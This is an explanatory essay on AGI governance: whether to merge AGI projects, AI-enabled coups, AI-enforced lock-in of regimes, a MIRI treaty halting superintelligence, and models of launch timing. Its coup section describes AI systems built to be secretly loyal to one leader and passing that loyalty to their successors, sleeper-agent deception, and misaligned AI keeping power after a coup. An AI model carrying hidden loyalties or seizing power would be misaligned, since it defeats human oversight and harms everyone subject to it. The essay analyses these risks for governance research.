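Even the High-tech Panopticon needs freedom officers, and officers can refuse orders. AI systems that did the work of officers, soldiers and civil servants would remove this check on rulers, so it matters greatly who controls the most capable systems. Several companies are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at practically all intellectual work. Some people want to merge these efforts into one project, run by one government or several jointly, so that no developer neglects safety for fear of losing the race. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that a commission of the US Congress has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

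### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging Western AGI projects would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could also slow a race among several companies, and teams inside a single project might still compete. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies have a reason to expose flaws in rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

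The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power would speed up its work, and a bigger lead over China would leave more time to pause later, when AI is about as capable as people but not yet far beyond them. But China might merge its own projects in response, and do it faster. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to hold it back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger to voters as a way to beat China would also find it awkward to pause when AI reached human level.

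Whether a single project would be better protected against theft is uncertain for similar reasons. It would have fewer security systems to break into and could use the best government security, but it would be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew big enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

Another argument for merging uses Bostrom's urn, with each project as a separate draw. If each project has a 5% chance of producing an AI system that takes over the world, and the projects fail independently, five projects have a 23% chance of at least one takeover. But companies that train similar models by similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together, and then one project would be only slightly safer than five.

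The main drawback of a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one competitor has now, and no rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can pay closer attention to one project than to five. Designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But without competitors, the project wouldn't need to sell good products to survive, so it would share its models only as long as the policy lasted. Forethought has seen no convincing plan for stopping a centralized project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

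The paper tentatively concludes that merging is bad on balance, but it describes this conclusion as very uncertain and says nobody should be confident that merging is good on balance. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend) below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates, and it doesn't model how the risks trade off.

A rough model shows how much depends on that number. It treats AI takeover and permanent dictatorship as total losses and assumes a 3% risk of dictatorship with several projects. The last column gives the highest risk of dictatorship at which a merger is still worthwhile.

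| Takeover risk, several projects | Takeover risk, one project | Acceptable risk of dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6% | 5.1% |
| 40% | 30% | 16.9% |
| 8% | 8% | 3.0% |
| 8% | 10% | 0.8% |

In the first two rows, a merger cuts the risk of takeover by a quarter. Someone who puts that risk at 40% without a merger can accept nearly 14 extra percentage points of dictatorship risk in return, while someone who puts it at 8% can accept about two. These two people could agree about everything else, including how dangerous a monopoly would be, and still disagree about the merger. In the last row, the merger provokes China into racing harder. The merger would then be worth doing only if it made dictatorship less likely, which is implausible.

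Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is much larger than the difference between one project and several. A good single project might only train the basic models and test their safety, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. A good arrangement with several competing projects might require every company to get permission from a central body before training a much more capable system. The two designs are quite similar, and both depend on the same government doing its job well.

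A merger isn't inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it, a second developer can split the market and still make a profit.

The project could instead belong to several countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a work in progress, examines this option, and MacAskill's contribution, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a plain-English draft treaty. On a Forethought podcast, Rose Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discuss Intelsat, the international consortium set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites, as one model. Under this model, a US-led coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a science project. Shared ownership would make it harder for one president to take control. But as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points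 out, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved fast enough. Its voting rules would then in effect be a world constitution, though its founders might think of them as the rules of a research consortium.

### How a few people could seize power

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers willing to shoot, officials who carry out orders, and workers who keep the economy going. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI that outperforms top human experts could end this dependence, even in an established democracy.

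The first is open loyalty to a leader. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to give them orders. The developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, without making clear which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will follow an illegal order. This can happen even if nobody is planning a coup when the army buys the robots. A rule that prevents it is also hard to write, because in a constitutional crisis, courts, legislators and the president may disagree about what is legal, and a robot may have only the information its commander has given it.

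The second is hidden loyalty. A chief executive whose company has replaced its researchers with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then build the same loyalty into the next, until the company was selling secretly loyal systems to the army. These systems would pursue their master's interests flexibly, as a human spy does, whereas a backdoor makes a model misbehave in response to a few chosen inputs. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, though in April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought such deception was still basic and easy to discover. Detection should improve too, but the auditors might have weaker AI than the company they audit.

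The third is exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues start from a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough computing power for 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI uses computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-level workers. Because they would never sleep, each would work almost five times as many hours as a person. Even the lowest figure equals the work of about five million people, a quarter of the number who work in research and development worldwide. Companies will probably keep the most dangerous abilities from the public and from most of their own staff, for good reasons. But a chief executive or a president may be able to demand unrestricted access, and could then use it to plan a coup.

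These routes reinforce one another. In a scenario set in 2030, the US government merges AI development into "Project Prometheus" under a director, Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later, fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has them make every future system secretly loyal to him. No outsider can detect this because no other organisation has comparable AI. After the army buys the systems and the President tries to escalate a conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. He thinks he is preventing a disaster, which makes the story more believable than one about a purely malicious leader.

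Buying AI systems from several independent suppliers reduces the risk of a military coup only if the systems outside the plotter's control would step in to stop it. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of being secretly under someone's control. With one supplier, the chance of a coup is 5%. With three, it falls to about 0.7% if a plotter needs to control two of them, but rises to about 14% if controlling any one of them is enough. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way.

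Davidson and colleagues also recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that outside experts audit models for hidden loyalties, and that no single person command enough military AI to take over. They advise governments to avoid a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They acknowledge that a determined leader could remove some of these protections, but still expect the protections to help, partly because many people who would seize power given an easy chance wouldn't go looking for one.

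### Making a regime permanent

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022) how rulers could use AGI to preserve a set of values or institutions more or less for ever. MacAskill recaps their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). "AGI and Lock-in" defines a feature of the world as locked in once only a few long-run outcomes remain possible, where previously people could have been quite unsure how it would turn out. A locked-in society can keep changing. If the United States or China became permanently dominant, its government might look very different in a thousand years, but which country became dominant would still have shaped everything that followed.

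If one power, or a close alliance, already dominated the world and wanted to preserve a constitution, each step toward doing so would remove something that has brought down or softened regimes in the past.

1. The rulers train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. People have to interpret a written constitution, and each generation can read it differently. An AGI could settle new cases as the drafters would have done. This removes successors who keep the official doctrine and change the policy, as Deng Xiaoping did.
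2. They copy the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and store them in many places. The regime's founding authority can then no longer die, as Stalin and Mao did.
3. They keep checking the working copies, which change as they learn, against the stored original. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means. It guards against the gradual loss of conviction that ended Soviet rule.
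4. They replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems loyal to the constitution. Palace coups, strikes and troops who won't fire on a crowd all disappear, and so do the sceptics at the top of the party whom Caplan considered the main threat.
5. They have these systems watch for anyone trying to build AI that isn't loyal, and stop them. Because the regime already dominates the world, it has no foreign army to fear and no richer, freer neighbour to embarrass it.

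Storing the constitution is the easy part. Suppose ten sites each have a 1% chance per year of losing their copy, and the regime replaces lost copies annually. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 1 in 10^20, so the constitution would almost certainly survive a billion years. But if war or sabotage had even a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying every site at once, the copies would last about a million years on average. Adding more sites would hardly help unless the same disaster couldn't reach them.

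Surprises from outside the regime could still occur, but MacAskill expects them to become rarer. New inventions have often upset the established order, but eventually there may be almost nothing important left to invent. Highly capable AI would also predict floods and epidemics better and keep rulers from losing power through their own mistakes.

The rulers might not need to oppress anybody. MacAskill argues that after AGI, most new minds will probably be artificial, and their makers will choose what those minds want. A ruler could therefore create a population that sincerely approves of him. In Ord's terms this would be a desired dystopia, which outsiders would find very hard to distinguish from a popular government. Individuals might also make their own beliefs permanent. A zealot, for instance, might modify his brain so that no evidence can shake his faith. If he also lives indefinitely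 and holds power, the rest of society has to live with beliefs he will never revise.

A single world power isn't strictly necessary. Two countries could sign a treaty and build their armies' AI systems to obey it, if each could examine the other's AI well enough to confirm this. A group might also keep a share of space for ever. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers it plausible that even a much stronger attacker couldn't take a star system, because star systems are extremely far apart and defenders could shield themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, the first division of space would last. MacAskill thinks this division could happen surprisingly soon after AGI, because sending small probes to every star in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would use only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours.

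A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objects that, without communication faster than light, distant settlements would drift apart and no culture could dominate for long. This would be right if settlers needed continual instructions from the capital, but a probe carrying the original AGI could check for drift itself. If a settlement drifted anyway, its neighbours couldn't reconquer it, because distance would protect disloyal settlements as well as loyal ones. A regime spread over many stars might therefore lose territory and never regain it.

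### Lasting until the next technology

A regime can use each period of power to secure a longer one, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a dictator might use ten secure years to gain twenty more. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has technology that makes power permanent.

If the periods keep doubling, it takes 17 of them to pass a million years and 27 to pass a billion, and the regime has to survive every one. With a 90% chance of surviving each period, it has about a 17% chance of lasting a million years and a 6% chance of lasting a billion. If the risk of collapse instead starts at 10% and halves in each later period, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. Under the power law that Uhlig and colleagues found for political regimes since 1900, the chance of surviving each doubling would stay at about one half, and only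 about one regime in 130,000 would survive 17 of them.

MacAskill's argument depends on each period of power making the next one safer. AI might do this, since each of the five steps removes a danger permanently. This usually doesn't happen in ordinary politics, because secret police and loyal generals age along with the dictator.

The same process could also preserve good values. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have steered the very long-term future roughly as they wanted, without knowing it. Their constitution has kept recognizable versions of some liberal values alive for more than two centuries. The founders' influence would last much longer if the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values.

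People with power would have strong reasons to try to keep it for ever. If they could live indefinitely, they would benefit personally. They might also think it reckless to give up power, because somebody worse could take over later. Fascists, communists and liberals could all reason this way about one another.

### If everything except extinction washes out

The opposing view, persistence scepticism, is that nothing short of extinction has lasting effects. Empires fall, religions change and dictators die, so whatever rulers impose this century will make no predictable difference in a million years.

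Persistence scepticism supports a narrower rule than maxipok. If it is true, tyranny and stagnation always end, so they aren't existential catastrophes and there is no need to make sacrifices to avoid them. The remaining goal is to maximize the chance that human-originating civilization survives, a rule that MacAskill and Assadi call Max-PS in *Beyond Existential Risk*.

The two rules can lead to opposite choices. Safeguard A in the earlier example was rejected under maxipok because it cut the risk of extinction by six points but made a stable dystopia nine points likelier. Under Max-PS it is accepted, on the assumption that the dystopia will pass. One doesn't have to be a firm sceptic to agree, since the safeguard is better whenever the chance that the dystopia would fade away is above one third. Persistence scepticism is therefore a dangerous belief to get wrong, because it leads people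 to favour strong rulers who are expected not to last.

Max-PS also gives no support to preventing AI from killing everyone, probably the most popular cause among people who follow maxipok. An AI system that did this would most likely go on to build its own civilization, descended from ours, so human-originating civilization would survive. Most people will find this conclusion absurd. They can avoid it by saying that a civilization run by AI would be worse than one run by people, but then they are predicting that who holds power this century will affect the quality of the distant future. MacAskill points out that if they make this prediction about people and AI, they have no strong reason to refuse to consider a similar one about the United States and China.

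Preventing extinction may also matter less than it seems, because others could replace humanity. MacAskill thinks a successor species on Earth is more likely than not, and that there is about a 50% chance aliens would settle our part of the universe if we didn't. That leaves a chance of very roughly 25% that nobody replaces us. If the replacements would be about as good as humanity, preventing extinction is around 75% less valuable than it would be if nobody could replace us. For a safeguard that permanently reduces the future's value by 5%, such as the world government in the bioterrorism case, the break-even extinction risk would rise from 5% to 20%.

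History supports the sceptics, since nearly everything people have built has fallen apart or changed beyond recognition. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where nobody can predict the ball's path while the wheel is spinning, but the ball always settles in one slot. Past change had causes, such as death and foreign competition, and if technology removes those causes, there is no reason to expect the change to continue. This argument shows that permanence is possible, but not how likely it is. MacAskill expects our uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. These are personal judgements that depend on AGI arriving soon and speeding up technology enormously.

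### Whether the goals would stay fixed

Nobody can preserve a goal in an AGI without first giving it that goal, so the whole procedure depends on this first step. At the end of 2026, developers' methods for aligning and monitoring models are still imperfect. A network trained by reward can learn a different goal from the one its trainers wanted. In a LessWrong discussion, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter mentions a network that learned to identify measuring rulers instead of tumours. Researchers could describe that mistake in plain words once they found it, but the commenter suspects, without strong evidence, that the mistaken goals of more complex systems will be much harder to describe. Another commenter points out that when researchers replace part of a network with a module that does what they think the part does, the result often doesn't work. If people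 can't reliably read a network's goals, they can't certify that it will enforce a constitution, or that a treaty partner's army will.

Comparing copies of an AGI with the original can reveal that a copy has changed, but not that the original was wrong. If the first AGI slightly misinterprets the constitution, the backups and loyalty checks will preserve the mistake. The world could then end up permanently under rules that nobody, including the dictator, chose.

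Internal drift is a separate problem. A frozen AGI can't adapt to new circumstances, and one that learns may change its goals as it does so. If each update had a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a change that the checks missed, the chance of at least one such change in 1,000 updates would be 63%. Comparing every version with the original, rather than with the previous version, helps because a change missed once can still be caught at the next comparison. It helps less if the original has a blind spot, or if the copy has become so much cleverer that it can easily fool the original. Some questions would also have no clear answer. Davidson remarks that people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, and that their morals didn't survive later discoveries. An AGI trained to enforce a medieval constitution would have had to decide what its drafters would have thought about evolution.

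Rulers could also fight each other. An alliance that wants to lock in a constitution must first agree on one, and its members would know this was their last chance to get their way, so the negotiations could be unusually dangerous. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who makes digital copies of himself and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with them. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. But people with identical characters can still want incompatible things, and each copy might want to be the one who gives the orders. An AGI that aimed to uphold the constitution, not to hold power itself, would have less reason to fight its copies. But this plan would appeal less to somebody like Stalin, because the AGI would keep enforcing the constitution even if he changed his mind.

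MacAskill accepts that a dictator who kept that freedom might use it well, by handing back power or thinking carefully about what is right, but he considers this unlikely because nobody would be in a position to argue with the dictator.

### Rule by a person or by an AI system

A single AI project is supposed to make AI takeover less likely but make it easier for a person to take over. That trade-off is attractive only if the person would be a better ruler than the AI. Davidson tentatively concludes in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that the person might well be worse.

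Davidson expects the average AI system to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does. He argues that evolution favored selfishness and cruelty in people whenever these traits were advantageous, and that everyday life still rewards them to some extent, but that developers can constantly monitor AI systems and reward them for honesty and kindness. He thought the models of early 2025 were already kinder and more patient than most people.

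However, the relevant comparison is between the AI systems and the people that would actually seize power. Suppose character is scored from 0 to 10, with higher scores being better. Nine in ten AI systems score 8 and the rest score 1, while six in ten people score 6 and the rest score 4. The AI systems are better on average, at 7.3 against 5.2. But if only those who score below 5 ever seize power, the AI rulers score 1 and the human rulers score 4. Davidson accepts that this kind of selection makes AI takeover look worse. He thinks the effect is moderate, because an AI system might seize power out of a lack of respect for human control rather than bad values. Training could have made it fairly kind even if it failed to make it obedient.

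The people most likely to seize the world also tend to be more narcissistic and ruthless than average, and some are vengeful or sadistic. An AI system with strange goals would have no reason to torture its enemies for fun. Davidson adds that a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to make an enormous blunder, for example with threats or new weapons, but might avoid this by listening to AI advisers.

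He also gives good reasons to doubt his own conclusion. Developers increasingly train AI systems on automated tasks, such as programming, that reward results and teach very little about kindness. A system trained mostly this way might use the future for something people would consider nearly worthless. And a dictator who already had everything would have less reason to be cruel than one still fighting for power.

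Several replies in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* depend on how hard alignment is. One commenter thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, and expects the growing use of training by results to make it hard. Another says the relevant comparison for alignment research is between worlds that barely fail to solve alignment and worlds that barely succeed. This comparison somewhat favours Davidson, because an almost aligned AI system would probably keep some human values.

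The most serious objection is that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to kill everyone. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, and most of what people want, such as being loved or feared, requires other people. As long as people exist, a bad regime can also give way to a better one. A sceptic replies that Hitler needed other Germans to cooperate, whereas a ruler who could replace everybody with AI systems might find them better company. The objector guesses that most people would still prefer human company.

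The point about recovery is correct for an ordinary dictatorship but much weaker for one that has gone through all five steps, because those steps exist to prevent recovery. A human dictator with a loyal AI army may leave billions of people alive but with almost no chance of ever changing how they live. Whether that is better than extinction depends on how he treats them.

Suppose an AI takeover would preserve 30% of the future's value and a permanent human dictatorship 10%. To break even, a merger would then have to remove about 1.3 points of takeover risk for each point of dictatorship risk it adds. If the values are swapped, it would have to remove only about 0.8 points. Davidson's question therefore affects the answer, but less than the disagreement over whether takeover risk is nearer 8% or 40%.

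An attempted coup may also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems to carry it out, and can't easily use people to control those systems at the same time. If the systems were secretly misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves. If a merger made coup attempts four percentage points more likely, and a quarter of those attempts ended this way, the risk of AI takeover would rise by one percentage point.

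## A lasting halt to advanced AI

A single AI project could become a dictator's tool, and competing projects could race one another into disaster. Governments might avoid both dangers, at least for a time, by stopping everyone from building the most capable systems. Researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have worked out this option in the most detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all intellectual work. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) was an earlier draft moratorium that drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

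Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence. But their case for a ban doesn't require much pessimism. They report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

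### What the treaty would ban

The treaty would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors from both the US and China must approve the run and its methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
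| Above 10^23, to train an existing model further | Banned |

For comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep running existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for things like medicine and self-driving cars.

A cap on computation alone would soon fail, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and its makers wouldn't need permission. The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Scher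 and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the halt last.

Chips are the easiest part to check. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in facilities open to inspectors. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a hidden cluster below the limit couldn't do much. Inspectors could track new chips fairly easily, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones.

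Research is harder to detect, because a few people with ordinary computers could be working on a new method. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors could interview such staff, place auditors in high-risk organizations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Countries would also have to open suspicious sites within 24 hours if the treaty's Executive Council demanded it. But the Council would at first consist of the US and China and would act only by consensus, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites.

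Treaty members would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that persisted in building superintelligence. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if it had never joined. They could not annex territory or change its government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. That promise wouldn't bind a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty, which might well treat an air strike as an act of war.

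### How the halt would end

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier MIRI survey of strategies, says the halt should last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting it. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the AI. World leaders might add further conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment.

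The treaty has no end date and includes none of these conditions as rules. It defines superintelligence as the ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so even a perfectly benevolent system with that ability would be illegal until the Executive Council amended the treaty. Every Council member must agree to an amendment, so either the US or China could keep the ban in force forever.

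Other powers may want seats on the Council, and adding them would make the treaty more legitimate but harder to end. Suppose that, once superintelligence is safe to build, each member has an 80% chance of accepting that it is safe. If they decide independently, two members will both agree 64% of the time, but five will all agree only 33% of the time. They could try again at later meetings, though a government that benefits from the ban would probably keep refusing.

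A country could withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice, but first it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want these provisions because one country's departure could restart the race, but the provisions would also make the halt hard to end.

### Two routes to a stable dystopia

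Barnett and Scher compare the halt with three alternatives, rating each option by judgement rather than with a model. In the first, the US government runs a national project to build superintelligence before anyone else and dominate the world. In the second, companies carry on much as they do now under light-touch regulation. In the third, rival countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

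| Strategy | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Even to its supporters, then, bad lock-in is the halt's weakest point, and it could come about through stagnation or through control.

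The MIRI proposals are much narrower than the permanent end to all technological development that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. They would not restrict physics, medicine or most engineering, would permit AI for specific applications, and would hold back general-purpose AI only until people can build it safely. A ten-year halt would only delay general-purpose AI, and even a permanent one might not amount to permanent stagnation, because there may be other ways to increase humanity's abilities. Barnett and Scher mention improving human intelligence and copying human brains into computers. A permanent halt would amount to stagnation if those routes failed, or if frightened governments banned them too.

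A temporary halt could become permanent without anyone choosing that outcome. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares the problem to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, people put it off again. Even people with consistent preferences can keep delaying if the decision always belongs to those who are neither very old nor very ill. They have reason to wait a few decades, and by then their successors have the same reason. Competition usually prevents such delays, but a tightly enforced global treaty would remove the competition.

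A halt could also lead to dystopia through the body that enforces it. Bostrom repeats his warning that strong enforcement could turn totalitarian, and Barnett and Scher call centralized control of computing a "major risk". They list how to avoid authoritarianism during a long moratorium among the problems that still need research. Their examples of possible answers include mutual deterrence and controls that several parties must operate jointly.

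Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty would intrude on very few people. It would require monitoring data centres and AI specialists rather than making everyone wear a camera, and hardly any individual owns 16 H100 chips. Governments already inspect nuclear plants, and the US restricts the publication of nuclear research. Narrow powers, joint control and transparency would help prevent abuse.

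This reply is convincing as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of chips. A two-year training run on 16 H100s would take 32 years on one. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after a little over three years a single chip could do the equivalent of that run within a year. If the research ban cut progress to a tenth of that pace, reaching that point would take about three decades. The authority would then have to lower its limits to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would certainly not be "morally desirable". A ten-year halt could probably avoid this problem, but a century-long halt would have to stop almost all progress in training methods, including research done in secret.

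They also argue that going ahead without a treaty is more likely to end in tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. The greater that risk of tyranny, the more risk a halt can carry and still be worthwhile. Suppose a halt cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%, and that tyranny, like extinction, counts as a total loss. If going ahead carries no risk of tyranny, the halt is worthwhile if its own risk of stable dystopia is below about 8%. If going ahead carries a 5% risk of tyranny, that limit rises to about 13%.

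### The price of delay

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The galaxies around ours contain roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity would lose about 10^14 potential lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concluded that this favors caution, even though it sounds like an argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of that time, or ten million years. A fifty-year halt would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than five millionths of a percentage point. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-ten-million chance that the halt never ended would be as bad as a century of delay.

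Someone who counts all future generations should care very little about how long a halt lasts compared with what might go wrong during it. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), waiting to launch a superintelligence gives researchers time to make it safer, but also exposes humanity to dangers that a successful one would remove, such as engineered pandemics. Waiting makes sense as long as another year increases the chance of a safe launch by more than those dangers reduce it. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to launch with a risk of a few per cent.

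The model extends easily to a halt that might become permanent, since permanence is one more risk in each year of waiting. Suppose a launch today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, research reduces this risk by 3% of its current level each year, and other existential dangers amount to 0.1% a year. The table adds a yearly chance that the halt leads to permanent stagnation or tyranny, which counts as a total loss.

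| Yearly chance of becoming permanent | Best length of halt | AI risk at launch | Chance of a good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 years | 3% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 39 years | 6% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 6 years | 16% | 80.4% |
| 1% | No halt | 20% | 80% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a small institutional risk can remove most of the benefit of a long halt. If the halt has a 0.5% chance each year of becoming permanent, it is barely better than launching at once. A reauthorization clause would lower this risk, but the race would resume before AI was safe if the treaty lapsed too early. Faster safety research would shorten the wait. If the AI risk fell by 10% a year instead of 3%, a halt would be worthwhile even with a 1% yearly chance of becoming permanent, and the best length would be about seven years.

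### What delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might develop treatments that would save most of them. Bostrom's 2026 paper sets future generations aside and asks what would be best for people who already exist. (The 2003 paper had already noted that speed matters more on this view.)

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everybody, launching immediately gives people more expected years than never launching if

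(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would propose never launching, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Let m0 be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p0 the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r the continuous rate at which safety research reduces that risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

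t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. It gives these results:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 1.6 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

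Waiting achieves little if safety improves slowly, and people keep dying in the meantime. If safety improves fast, a short wait is enough. The formula also implies that everyone who waits should launch at the same level of risk, whatever the initial risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that level is about 19%. In the earlier example, where a 20% risk falls by 3% a year, people who consider only their own survival should launch at once, while somebody who counts future generations would wait 60 years, even if they all agreed on every fact about AI.

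Bostrom suggests that safety research may go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous, because they can then study that system directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Old, ill and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would favor launching sooner. Better medicine without superintelligence would favor waiting longer. Bostrom calculates that if a treatment were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years would expose people to less risk of death than waiting 10 years does now. Research on ageing might therefore do more than any argument to make a long halt acceptable.

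Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter in the paper's LessWrong discussion expects people to quote its surgery metaphor (a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal illness) in favour of acceleration, although the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that concern for existing people may be only part of a sound moral view. That is reasonable, but if another part, even a small one, were concern for future generations, it could outweigh the rest if it counted lives as "Astronomical Waste" does. Existing people also care about more than their own lifespans. Many would refuse a 19% chance that their children and everyone else would die, even in exchange for a good chance of living for centuries.

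### How much risk economists would accept for growth

Economists have asked how much extinction risk a planner acting for everybody should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends largely on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. Doubling your consumption cuts the value of your next dollar to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

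In the simplest model in Charles Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs. A planner chooses how many years to run it, then switches it off and keeps the gains. A year of life is initially worth about six times a year's consumption.

| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
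|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

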